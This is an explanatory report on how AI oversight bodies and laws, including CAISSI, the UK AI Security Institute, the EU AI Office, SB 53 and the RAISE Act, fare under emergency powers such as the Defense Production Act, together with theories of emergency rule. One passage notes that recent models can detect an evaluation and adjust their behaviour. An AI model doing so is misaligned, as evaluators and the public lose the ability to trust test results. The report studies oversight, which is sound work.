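# AI oversight under emergency powers and wartime mobilization

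## AI oversight bodies, emergency powers and what it means to survive

Governments at war or in a declared emergency gain legal powers that they otherwise lack. They may direct private industry, classify information, investigate people and skip procedures that would normally slow a decision. These powers long predate outside checks on artificial intelligence. The first government institutes for testing advanced AI models opened in 2023, and the American and European laws written for such models began to apply only in 2025 and 2026. The question is which checks on AI keep working once a government mobilizes, meaning that it redirects industry, research and labour to a war or emergency effort by order, contract or priority rule.

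Suppose a country is three weeks into a war, and its defence ministry wants to start using an AI model tomorrow to find weaknesses in enemy computer networks. An outside evaluator has had the model for a month and has measured how skilled it is, but says it needs two more weeks to finish checking whether the model stops when an operator tells it to and stays inside the network it was aimed at. Ministry officials answer that people will die if they wait that long. The officials may well be right, and so may the evaluator. Whether to wait is a military judgement, but what happens to the evaluator afterwards depends a good deal on what kind of body it is and what legal backing it has.

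### How the checks work in peacetime

An oversight mechanism is any body or procedure that lets someone outside the chain of command see, report on or stop what people inside it are doing. Six kinds matter for AI.

An audit compares conduct with a standard. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and writes a report on whether, for example, a company ran the safety checks it promised or an agency spent its money as the legislature intended.

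Independent evaluators are organisations outside the AI developer that test its models or review its safety claims. One recent test, DualChem, measures how far AI models help with chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The company Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Experts assembled 600 questions, which Scale kept private because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without having the skill. Scale then ran roughly 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Such testing is slow, and it is getting harder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so a clean first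 result is weak evidence that a model is safe. For these reasons, an evaluator's request for two more weeks can be a normal part of the work.

Evaluators also need AI companies' consent to test their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test models, but in the United States even those institutes need the companies' agreement to get access.

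A whistleblower channel is a protected way for an insider to report wrongdoing or danger. It needs a named recipient, such as a regulator or a legislative committee, and a rule against punishing the person who uses it. An inspector general is a government official who audits and investigates an agency and reports to both the legislature and the agency's head. Reporting to both is essential to the role because it prevents an agency head from simply suppressing unwelcome findings.

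In a legislative inquiry, a committee summons witnesses, demands documents and usually questions people in public. Court review starts only when somebody brings a case. Rost's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The judges could not check the program's method because it was a trade secret. They allowed its use, but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting the score decide a sentence. A court can therefore impose conditions on a system it cannot inspect. In national security cases it may not impose even conditions, since judges often accept the government's judgement, a practice called judicial deference.

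### The public bodies and rules in December 2026

Each of these mechanisms has a legal footing, which may be a constitution, a statute, an executive order, a contract or a voluntary promise. The footing largely determines who can remove the mechanism. The main public bodies and rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are as follows.

| Body or rule | Legal footing | Who can end it | What it can compel |
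|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026 | Executive decision; still without a statute of its own in June 2026 | The president or the Secretary of Commerce; Congress, by cutting its money | Nothing; developers give access by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision of 2023, without a statute of its own | Ministers | Nothing; developers give access by agreement |
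| EU AI Office | European Commission decision of 2024, with tasks under the EU AI Act | The Commission can reorganise the office; only the EU's legislators can remove the duties in the Act | Documents, access to models for testing, and fines, through the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | State statute, in force since January 2026 | The state legislature; Congress, by overriding state law; the courts | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
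| New York's RAISE Act | State statute, taking effect on 1 January 2027 | The state legislature; Congress, by overriding state law; the courts | Registration, published safety frameworks and incident reports |

The American centre has the weakest footing and the most eventful recent history. It began as the AI Safety Institute and sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after a presidential order of 29 September 2026. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre relies on cooperation with companies. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft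 and xAI to test models before deployment. The centre's current mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. It also gives the centre the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which fits awkwardly with safety testing.

A bill to establish the centre in statute cleared the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Five months later, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described how the centre had operated without a statute. Two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had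 no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Some critics feared that the White House might mute the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring more money and standing, and both could be right.

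According to the same report, the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems no longer appeared. But the centre still publishes advice on how to test. NIST's list of publications in early December includes new CAISSI guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps a person do something dangerous. Congress was asking about results for named systems, which an outsider would need to judge a particular model.

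Meanwhile, part of the federal work has moved into classified channels. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, calls for a classified process to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, so a developer may offer no access at all, and the order disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement. An American evaluator in the position of the one above would therefore need the developer's agreement to get its two weeks.

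In the United States, state oversight is more firmly established than federal oversight, but its powers are narrower. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these lets a state hold a model back while testing continues. New York's act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and that the state's public records law does not cover the reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists fines of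 up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The offices that carry out the act are very new. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general set up an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Because this arrangement rests on a statute, a governor can't undo it alone, but Congress could override it. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

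Of the bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office belongs to an institution that can insist on testing a model. The Commission has held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, so nobody has yet seen how well they work under serious pressure.

### Four ways a crisis reaches oversight

**Orders to industry.** A government can require a developer to put the war effort first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give priority to defence orders and direct parts of private industry. Such an order can disrupt an evaluation without mentioning evaluators. It brings the delivery date forward, managers reassign the engineers who were answering the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator loses the two weeks. Contracts can have the same effect. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026), written after the Pentagon's break with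 the AI company Anthropic, argues that the boundary between civilian and military AI depends on contracts and politics, and that contracts can change overnight.

**Secrecy.** Classification limits who may examine an AI system and whom they may tell about it. Secret projects are also compartmentalized, meaning each person learns only what their own task requires, so an evaluator cleared to test a model may not be cleared to learn what the ministry uses it for. Ryan worries that no public, independent check can establish whether the agreed safeguards work for AI on classified military networks. Governments can also keep oversight arrangements secret without an emergency. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework by August 2026 but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework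 was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

**Suspended procedures.** The government waives a step that the law normally requires, such as a test before purchase, a notice period or a hearing. The official reason is nearly always a lack of time. War can also suspend a procedure without anyone deciding to. *Managing the AI Future* (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, 2026) considers the digital payroll of the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, which serves more than 800,000 people in a region that took 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. If officials added AI to that system, a right to question its decisions would be of little use on a day when a strike had cut the connection or the records were incomplete.

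**Investigation or removal of people.** A mechanism can keep its statute and budget but lose the people who made it work. Superiors can dismiss them, withdraw their security clearances, leave posts empty or open loyalty investigations, which are official inquiries into whether a person's beliefs or associations make them unfit for a post or for access to secrets. The turnover at the American centre in 2026 shows that superiors need little legal authority to remove people whose posts are not protected by statute. It is poor evidence about emergencies, though, because the public accounts do not link those departures to any emergency power.

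### Four tests and four outcomes

Counting the oversight bodies that still exist after a crisis would greatly overstate how well oversight survived. Aqrawi-Whitcomb describes an "institutional mirage", in which a system looks governed on paper but the staff, records and connections needed to govern it have worn away. Four tests of survival check whether a body still functions in practice.

- **Access:** can the overseer still see the model, the records and the people it needs?
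- **Independence:** who can dismiss the overseer or cut off its money, and does that power belong to those it oversees?
- **Reporting:** can the overseer tell anyone outside the chain of command what it found?
- **Effect:** can a finding change anything, for instance by delaying, limiting or withdrawing a system?

Three of these tests closely resemble ideas in political theory. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into information, debate and judgment, meaning that others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand reasons for it, and that body can impose consequences. By that standard, Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices as strong. The agency reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, hears outside advisers in public and can order recalls. The ratings are one analyst's judgement,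 as Rost acknowledges, but the example shows what a mechanism that passes in peacetime looks like. Rost treats independence as part of accountability. It is a separate test here because dismissals and funding cuts can directly disable an overseer without changing its formal powers.

The tests measure change, so their results depend on what a body could do before the emergency. A voluntary institute that could never block a release cannot lose that power in a war, but it can lose access or the freedom to publish.

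Each mechanism had one of four outcomes. It **kept working** if it continued to do its job and still passed the tests it had passed before the crisis. It **survived in form only** if it continued to exist and meet but failed one or more of those tests because of the crisis. It **was suspended** if the government stopped it or lifted the duty it enforced, either temporarily or with no end date. It **was turned to another purpose** if its staff or powers were used for the emergency effort, or to pursue people, instead of the checking it was set up to do.

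In the ministry example, suppose that before the war the evaluator could publish its findings and the ministry had to act on serious ones. Officials put the model into use tomorrow, without waiting for the evaluation. The evaluator keeps its access, finishes in two weeks and publishes what it safely can, and the ministry withdraws the model if the evaluation shows that it ignores a stop command. The evaluator still functions as oversight, even though officials overruled it on timing. The effect test requires only that its findings can affect decisions, not that it win every dispute.

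In another version of this case, the evaluator finishes on the same day, but its report is secret and goes only to the officials who ordered the deployment. The evaluator still has its access and its staff, but it has survived in form only because reporting has failed. If the ministry instead waives the testing requirement until the war ends, the evaluation has been suspended, and the length of the suspension depends on who decides that the war has ended. In a last version, the ministry hires the whole team to make the model better at breaking into networks. The team may be busier and better funded, and its members may think the work worthwhile, but the evaluation has been turned to another purpose and nobody is checking whether the model stops.

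## What emergency laws let governments do to AI companies and their overseers

A statute is good evidence of what powers officials have in an emergency, but not of whether they will use them. Governments leave broad powers unused for decades, and sometimes they get their way just by threatening to use a power that a court might not uphold. US law matters most because most leading AI developers are American, and it gives the president a great deal of power over them. The main US emergency laws don't mention AI evaluators, and would affect them mostly through what happens to the developers.

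### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) began in 1950 with seven titles. Congress let four expire in 1953, including those that allowed the government to requisition property and set prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets a federal agency attach a priority rating to a contract, and the supplier must then fill that order before its unrated ones. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this as routine in defence purchasing, including software. At an AI company, a rated order would put the government's jobs ahead of those of other customers using the same model. Under Title I, the president can also compel a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions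 the president chooses. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Officials have rarely used the allocation power, so courts have had few chances to decide how far it reaches. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country, although LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of laws that might support AI regulation, puts its last use before the end of the Cold War.

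Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production that national defence needs. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). LawAI points out that the government could write conditions into Title III contracts to help it track or license AI development. Outside testing could be one such condition.

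Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. Section 708 gives competitors a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out an agreement that the president has approved. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use such an agreement to adopt shared safety standards or to jointly slow the growth of their training runs. Section 703 lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service at higher pay, so a department could try to hire away an evaluator's staff by offering them more money. It could not force them to work for it, because Title I's power to compel contracts excludes employment contracts.

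These powers depend on the meaning of "national defense", which is much wider in the act than in ordinary speech. The statutory definition, quoted by the Mercatus Center, covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, help for other countries' critical infrastructure, and any directly related activity, as well as emergency preparedness. A model that finds weaknesses in computer networks would easily fit this definition. The 1950 definition centred on the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defence. Levin (2025), in testimony to a House committee, described how Congress had changed the act since then. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have used the widening definition to subsidise favoured industries.

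The president can issue an order without declaring an emergency, provided he or she deems it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential. The statute ties that finding to market-wide control, so a single order to one AI company would probably not need it, although the Congressional Research Service treats it as a condition on all of Title I. A House bill, which the Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

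Most of the act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap spending law, which took effect when the president signed it on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Taxpayers for Common Sense counts one earlier lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and another in October and November 2025.

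The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few sections of the act never expire. One of them, section 707, shields a company from damages and penalties for anything it does or fails to do in obeying an order under the act. If obeying an order leads a company to break a contract that gives an evaluator access, the evaluator may be unable to recover damages.

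### How the DPA created a duty to report safety tests

Emergency powers can create oversight as well as remove it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make developers of the largest AI models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, report to the Commerce Department. Developers had to describe their training runs and the security around them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how those weights were protected. LawAI traces this reporting duty to section 705 of the DPA. The department began enforcing the duty in January 2024, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

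Republican politicians, libertarian writers and some industry lobbyists questioned whether this was legal, arguing that the act is about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI finds both arguments weak, and the act does not require an emergency. The history of section 705 poses a bigger problem for the order. The Commerce Department had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed AI in 1994, whereas the 2023 duty had no end date. President George H.W. Bush had warned in 1992 that using the section to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

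No court settled the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it, so the reporting duty ended with the order. Section 705 remained law, and another president could use it again.

While it lasted, the reporting duty gave officials test results that they could otherwise only ask for. It did much less for anyone outside the government, because Section 705 keeps information confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The order also gave nobody the power to hold back a model's release, and neither does its nearest successor, the voluntary early-access arrangement of June 2026. The DPA let the government set up compulsory reporting within months and without a vote in Congress, so ending it took only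 one signature.

### Powers that need a declaration

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to limit open-ended emergencies. Declaring an emergency lets the government use powers in more than a hundred statutes, but the president must name the statutes it will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary. Presidents routinely renew emergencies. Roughly 50 national emergencies are in force, and the oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979.

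Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress twice voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The difficulty of ending emergencies makes the House bill on the DPA a weaker restraint. Some 50 emergencies are already in force, so a president would often have one to cite, although the order would still have to address that emergency.

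After declaring an emergency, presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. When an "unusual and extraordinary threat" comes wholly or largely from abroad, IEEPA lets the president investigate, regulate or block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. It does not let the president make an American developer build or deliver a model, but it might let the president stop one from giving access to a foreign evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute. A developer could argue in court that IEEPA's exemptions for information and personal communications protect that access. A president has already used IEEPA against an overseer. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions under it on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister.

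The Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include tariffs. President Trump had used that power to impose tariffs on most of the world. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they read a vast power into vague words. The other three justices in the majority thought that an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The ruling is good evidence that judges will sometimes read an emergency statute strictly, even when a president invokes national security. But importers had already been paying the tariffs for about a year, and the president can still use IEEPA to block transactions.

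Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. The equivalent power over wire communications requires a proclamation of war or a threat of war. Congress wrote the section for radio, telephones and telegraphs, and nobody has tested whether it covers a modern data centre's connections. LawAI ranks it among the less promising tools for AI regulation. If it did apply, an order closing those connections could cut off an evaluator who tests a model over the internet, along with every other user.

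Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including taking property and setting aside other laws. Ministers could therefore take an AI developer's property or suspend any statutory duty to test AI systems. They must believe that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak, and each measure must be proportionate. The regulations lapse within seven days of going before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

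The act also protects some oversight directly. Emergency regulations may not amend the Human Rights Act, and ministers must have regard to the need for Parliament and the senior courts to keep sitting. A British emergency also ends unless Parliament acts, which is an advantage over the American system, where Congress must act to end an emergency. But ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they turned to other laws, so nobody knows how well the limits would hold. The limits would also do little to protect the UK AI Security Institute, because it has no statute of its own and ministers could reassign its staff without emergency regulations.

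### Can the government order a different model?

An evaluation covers one version of a model, usually under particular conditions. If the government can make the developer supply a different version, the evaluation may be a poor guide to the model in use. This problem became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's model, Claude, without the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

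If the government wants the same model without the contract's usage limits, it can argue that the weights are identical and only the terms of sale differ, and that the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary. The company can reply that the limits are part of what it sells, that it offers nobody an unrestricted version, and that the act does not clearly require it to supply something it does not make.

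James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein discusses, thinks Congress should have stated such a duty clearly if it wanted one. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broader view. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support each side. A company may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation favors the government in this version of the dispute. That seems right, since the company would be handing over the same weights.

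An order to retrain the model is harder to defend. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) argues that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it produces a different and less predictable system. The government can answer that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. It could also point to Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions that Anthropic had already made for national security customers. The paper mentions Claude Gov to show that the company was willing to help, but Claude Gov also suggests that Anthropic makes variants on request.

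The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the FBI the power it wanted. The Defense Production Act explicitly lets the government compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position against an AI company.

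A company could also object on free speech grounds. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, applies that reasoning to AI, arguing that because Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of values, an order to train a new model with different values would compel the company to express them. The argument is plausible but untested. It is probably weaker for a model on a classified network, where no public audience would take the output for the company's own speech.

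There is also a dispute about who should control military conduct. Lee and colleagues take seriously the Pentagon's view that it should be Congress, the courts and the chain of command, not a supplier's contract. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), replied that Congress wrote the DPA to mobilise resources, not to help officials "extort American companies". Both positions are politically reasonable, but neither settles what the statute permits. Rozenshtein would prefer Congress to write rules for military AI, which would make much of the dispute unnecessary.

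The tariff ruling gives a company limited help, because the DPA plainly authorises some compulsion and only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine. The company's objection is stronger the further a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product. No court has ruled on these questions. An expert interviewed for the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said that the government had never used the act to force a company to provide a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate terms of service.

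Because defying an order is a crime, Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest and ask a judge to block the order within days. The government may often not need to issue an order, since, as Baker observes, having a power available can be enough to get a result. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Pentagon apparently dropped the DPA threat within the week in favour of a procurement measure.

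### What the AI laws leave out

The new AI laws mostly exclude war from their scope. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The exemption is permanent, so a government can rely on it without an emergency. But the word "exclusively" limits the exemption considerably. A developer that sells the same model to an army and to hospitals still has duties under the act for the civilian product. If the army lends its system to the police for ordinary crime, the act applies to that use.

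Article 46 is a true emergency clause. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems, which include some that police forces use, will normally have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, before use. A national authority will be able to allow a particular system into use earlier for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life. The permission is temporary, the assessment continues, and the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states. In urgent cases, police or civil protection agencies may start using a system first and ask for permission during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

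This is a much better design than a simple waiver, because the test still has to be finished and can still change the outcome. Its weakness is that the agency could already have acted on the results, and an order to delete a faulty match does little for someone who has been arrested because of it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence altogether and does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the convention gives no outside body the power to check whether they do.

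California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no clause that suspends them in an emergency, but California's law does have exceptions. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess the danger of a lawful military operation. Developers may also redact published documents to protect national security, but they must describe and explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's legislature amended its act in 2026 to follow California's closely. Neither state can enforce its law where it conflicts with a valid federal order.

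### An order to deploy an untested model

Suppose the Pentagon gives a California developer a priority order under Title I for a new model, to be delivered tomorrow. The company has finished training the model but has not released it. An outside evaluator has access to the model by contract and needs two more weeks to finish evaluating it.

| Law | Effect on the developer | Effect on the evaluator |
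|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Must put the order first, if the order is valid | May lose the engineers it relies on; could receive a priority order for its own services |
| DPA, section 707 | Owes no damages or penalties for obeying | May have no claim if the company cuts off access in order to obey |
| IEEPA | No duty to deliver | A foreign evaluator could lose access |
| Communications Act, section 606 | Could lose control of network links, if the section applies | Could lose remote access |
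| California's SB 53 | Must publish a report on the model and report serious incidents | Gains no right of access and no power to delay |

The developer's best argument is that the regulations allow it to reject the order because it does not yet supply this model to anyone. The Commerce Department could overrule it, and the developer would then probably deliver the model and sue. The evaluator has no comparable argument because the order is not addressed to it. Officials could also give the evaluator a priority order to test government systems first, which would take up the two weeks without forbidding the test. The DPA does not bar the evaluator from publishing what it has already found, but classification or its contract with the developer might.

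Some reporting duties would remain. Under SB 53, giving a model to a customer counts as deploying it, so the company must publish a report by the time it delivers the model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A careful reader might learn that the evaluator had not finished, unless the company redacted that part. The company would also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour rule would also apply from January 2027. If the company sold the same model in Europe, it would still have duties to the EU AI Office for the civilian version.

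If the Pentagon classified the deployment, the company could tell either state much less. Congress might still learn of the order, because an interagency committee reports to it on the use of Title I. But the committee is made up of executive branch officials, and it reports on how agencies use the power, not on whether the model was safe.

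## Arguments over whether limits on government hold in a crisis

Scholars were debating whether legal limits survive emergencies long before AI models existed. Most were thinking about courts, legislatures and civil liberties. Their theories are still relevant to AI evaluators because they concern who may declare an emergency, who may contradict the officials in charge and what ends the exceptional powers.

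### The case that limits fail or should yield

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, gave the most radical answer in *Political Theology* (1922). He argues that every legal rule assumes a normal situation. A rule that requires a public hearing, for example, assumes that people can safely gather for one. In chaos that assumption fails, and the rule no longer applies. He also argues that nobody can write rules for emergencies ahead of time, because "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated" (quoted in Criddle 2010, *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*). So somebody has to decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. Schmitt concludes that this person is the true sovereign and that law cannot bind them.

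Schmitt's inference from the unpredictable details of emergencies to unlimited power is weak. A constitution can't list every danger, but it can specify who declares an emergency, how long it lasts and who investigates it afterwards, none of which requires a forecast. Schmitt could answer that somebody must still decide whether officials obeyed those rules, and that in a real crisis it will be whoever commands the army. That is a fair warning about coups, but it poorly describes an elected government that expects to face voters and ask for a budget next year.

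Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, weigh costs and benefits to argue that judges should defer to the executive more in a crisis than in normal times. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they start from the premise that security and liberty trade off, so a greater threat justifies giving up more liberty. They argue that the executive knows more about threats than judges or legislators do and can act faster. According to *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, a summary on a legal blog, they see little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters on average when the executive makes a mistake. They also argue that critics have not shown any special danger in emergencies, such as panic, that would outweigh these advantages.

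*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) argues against the assumption that urgency favours discretion. When Holmes's daughter lay in a coma after a fall, two nurses rushed in to give her a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and read both aloud again. They took the time to check, despite the urgency, because the wrong blood could have killed her and people under pressure make predictable mistakes.

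A defender of deference can reply that hospitals see the same emergencies again and again, while there is no protocol for a new kind of attack. Holmes answers that people facing a new threat still have the usual weaknesses. They freeze, fixate on one danger and hate to admit mistakes. This seems right, but it proves less than Holmes wants. The nurses worked for the same hospital and their check took seconds, so the story supports having rules in an emergency more than it supports having outsiders enforce them. The story does apply rather well to AI testing, because even though wars differ, testing whether a model stops when an operator tells it to is much the same in each.

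Holmes also concedes that some rules do harm. A five-step checklist cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two-thirds within three months, and a federal office then banned the checklist for breaching rules on informed consent. An AI oversight rule could be as badly designed as those consent rules.

Deference also weakens statutory limits that depend on facts, because a condition restrains a president very little if judges accept his word that it has been met. An article in The Dispatch describes a law that President Trump could use only in an invasion, a rebellion or a situation in which regular forces could not execute the laws. A trial judge found that none of these existed. An appeals court overruled the judge, holding that the president's own assessment of the last condition deserved a high degree of deference.

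In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule go further and argue that law hardly constrains a modern president. A reviewer in The Austrian, a libertarian magazine, expresses some astonishment that they accept the failure of the separation of powers and welcome a dominant executive. Posner and Vermeule expect politics to restrain presidents, who need votes and public trust. In their article *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), they apply this idea to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They argue that Congress gave the executive large new powers in both cases, and that political processes explain this better than legal constraints do.

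The 2008 financial crisis is an awkward example for Posner and Vermeule's theory that politics, more than law, restrains the executive. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Aziz Huq's review of their book, opens at a White House meeting during the crisis. President Bush's officials wanted $700 billion to rescue the banks and could not spend it without a vote in Congress. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill, and Congress changed it before passing it. Posner and Vermeule could call that politics, but the officials had to bargain because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. Political restraint depends on voters knowing what the government did. If the theory is right, an evaluator that can publish its findings matters more, because courts would restrain the government less.

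### Limits built into the emergency itself

Other writers accept that governments need exceptional powers and try to control how those powers begin and end. Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, argued in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) that democracies had survived crises by concentrating power temporarily. His conditions for doing so included that the person who will hold the powers must not be the one who decides to create them, and that nobody may extend them beyond the crisis.

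The Roman Republic was the model for limited emergency rule. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not choose himself, so the consuls had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, could not start an offensive war and depended on the Senate for money. Rome appointed about 90 dictators in 300 years, and none broke the time limit. That record excludes Sulla and Julius Caesar, who revived the title much later with the backing of armies and without the time limit.

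In *The Law of the Exception*, Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) emphasize the separation between declaring an emergency and using emergency powers, and note that the Roman dictatorship was meant to restore the old order rather than change it. They also observe that stable modern democracies seldom use their constitutional emergency clauses. Their legislatures instead pass ordinary statutes, which have no built-in reason to expire.

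Ackerman thinks it would be odd to replace an experienced president just as a crisis begins, and relies on the legislature instead. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. After about seven months, the emergency would end if more than 20% voted against extending it.

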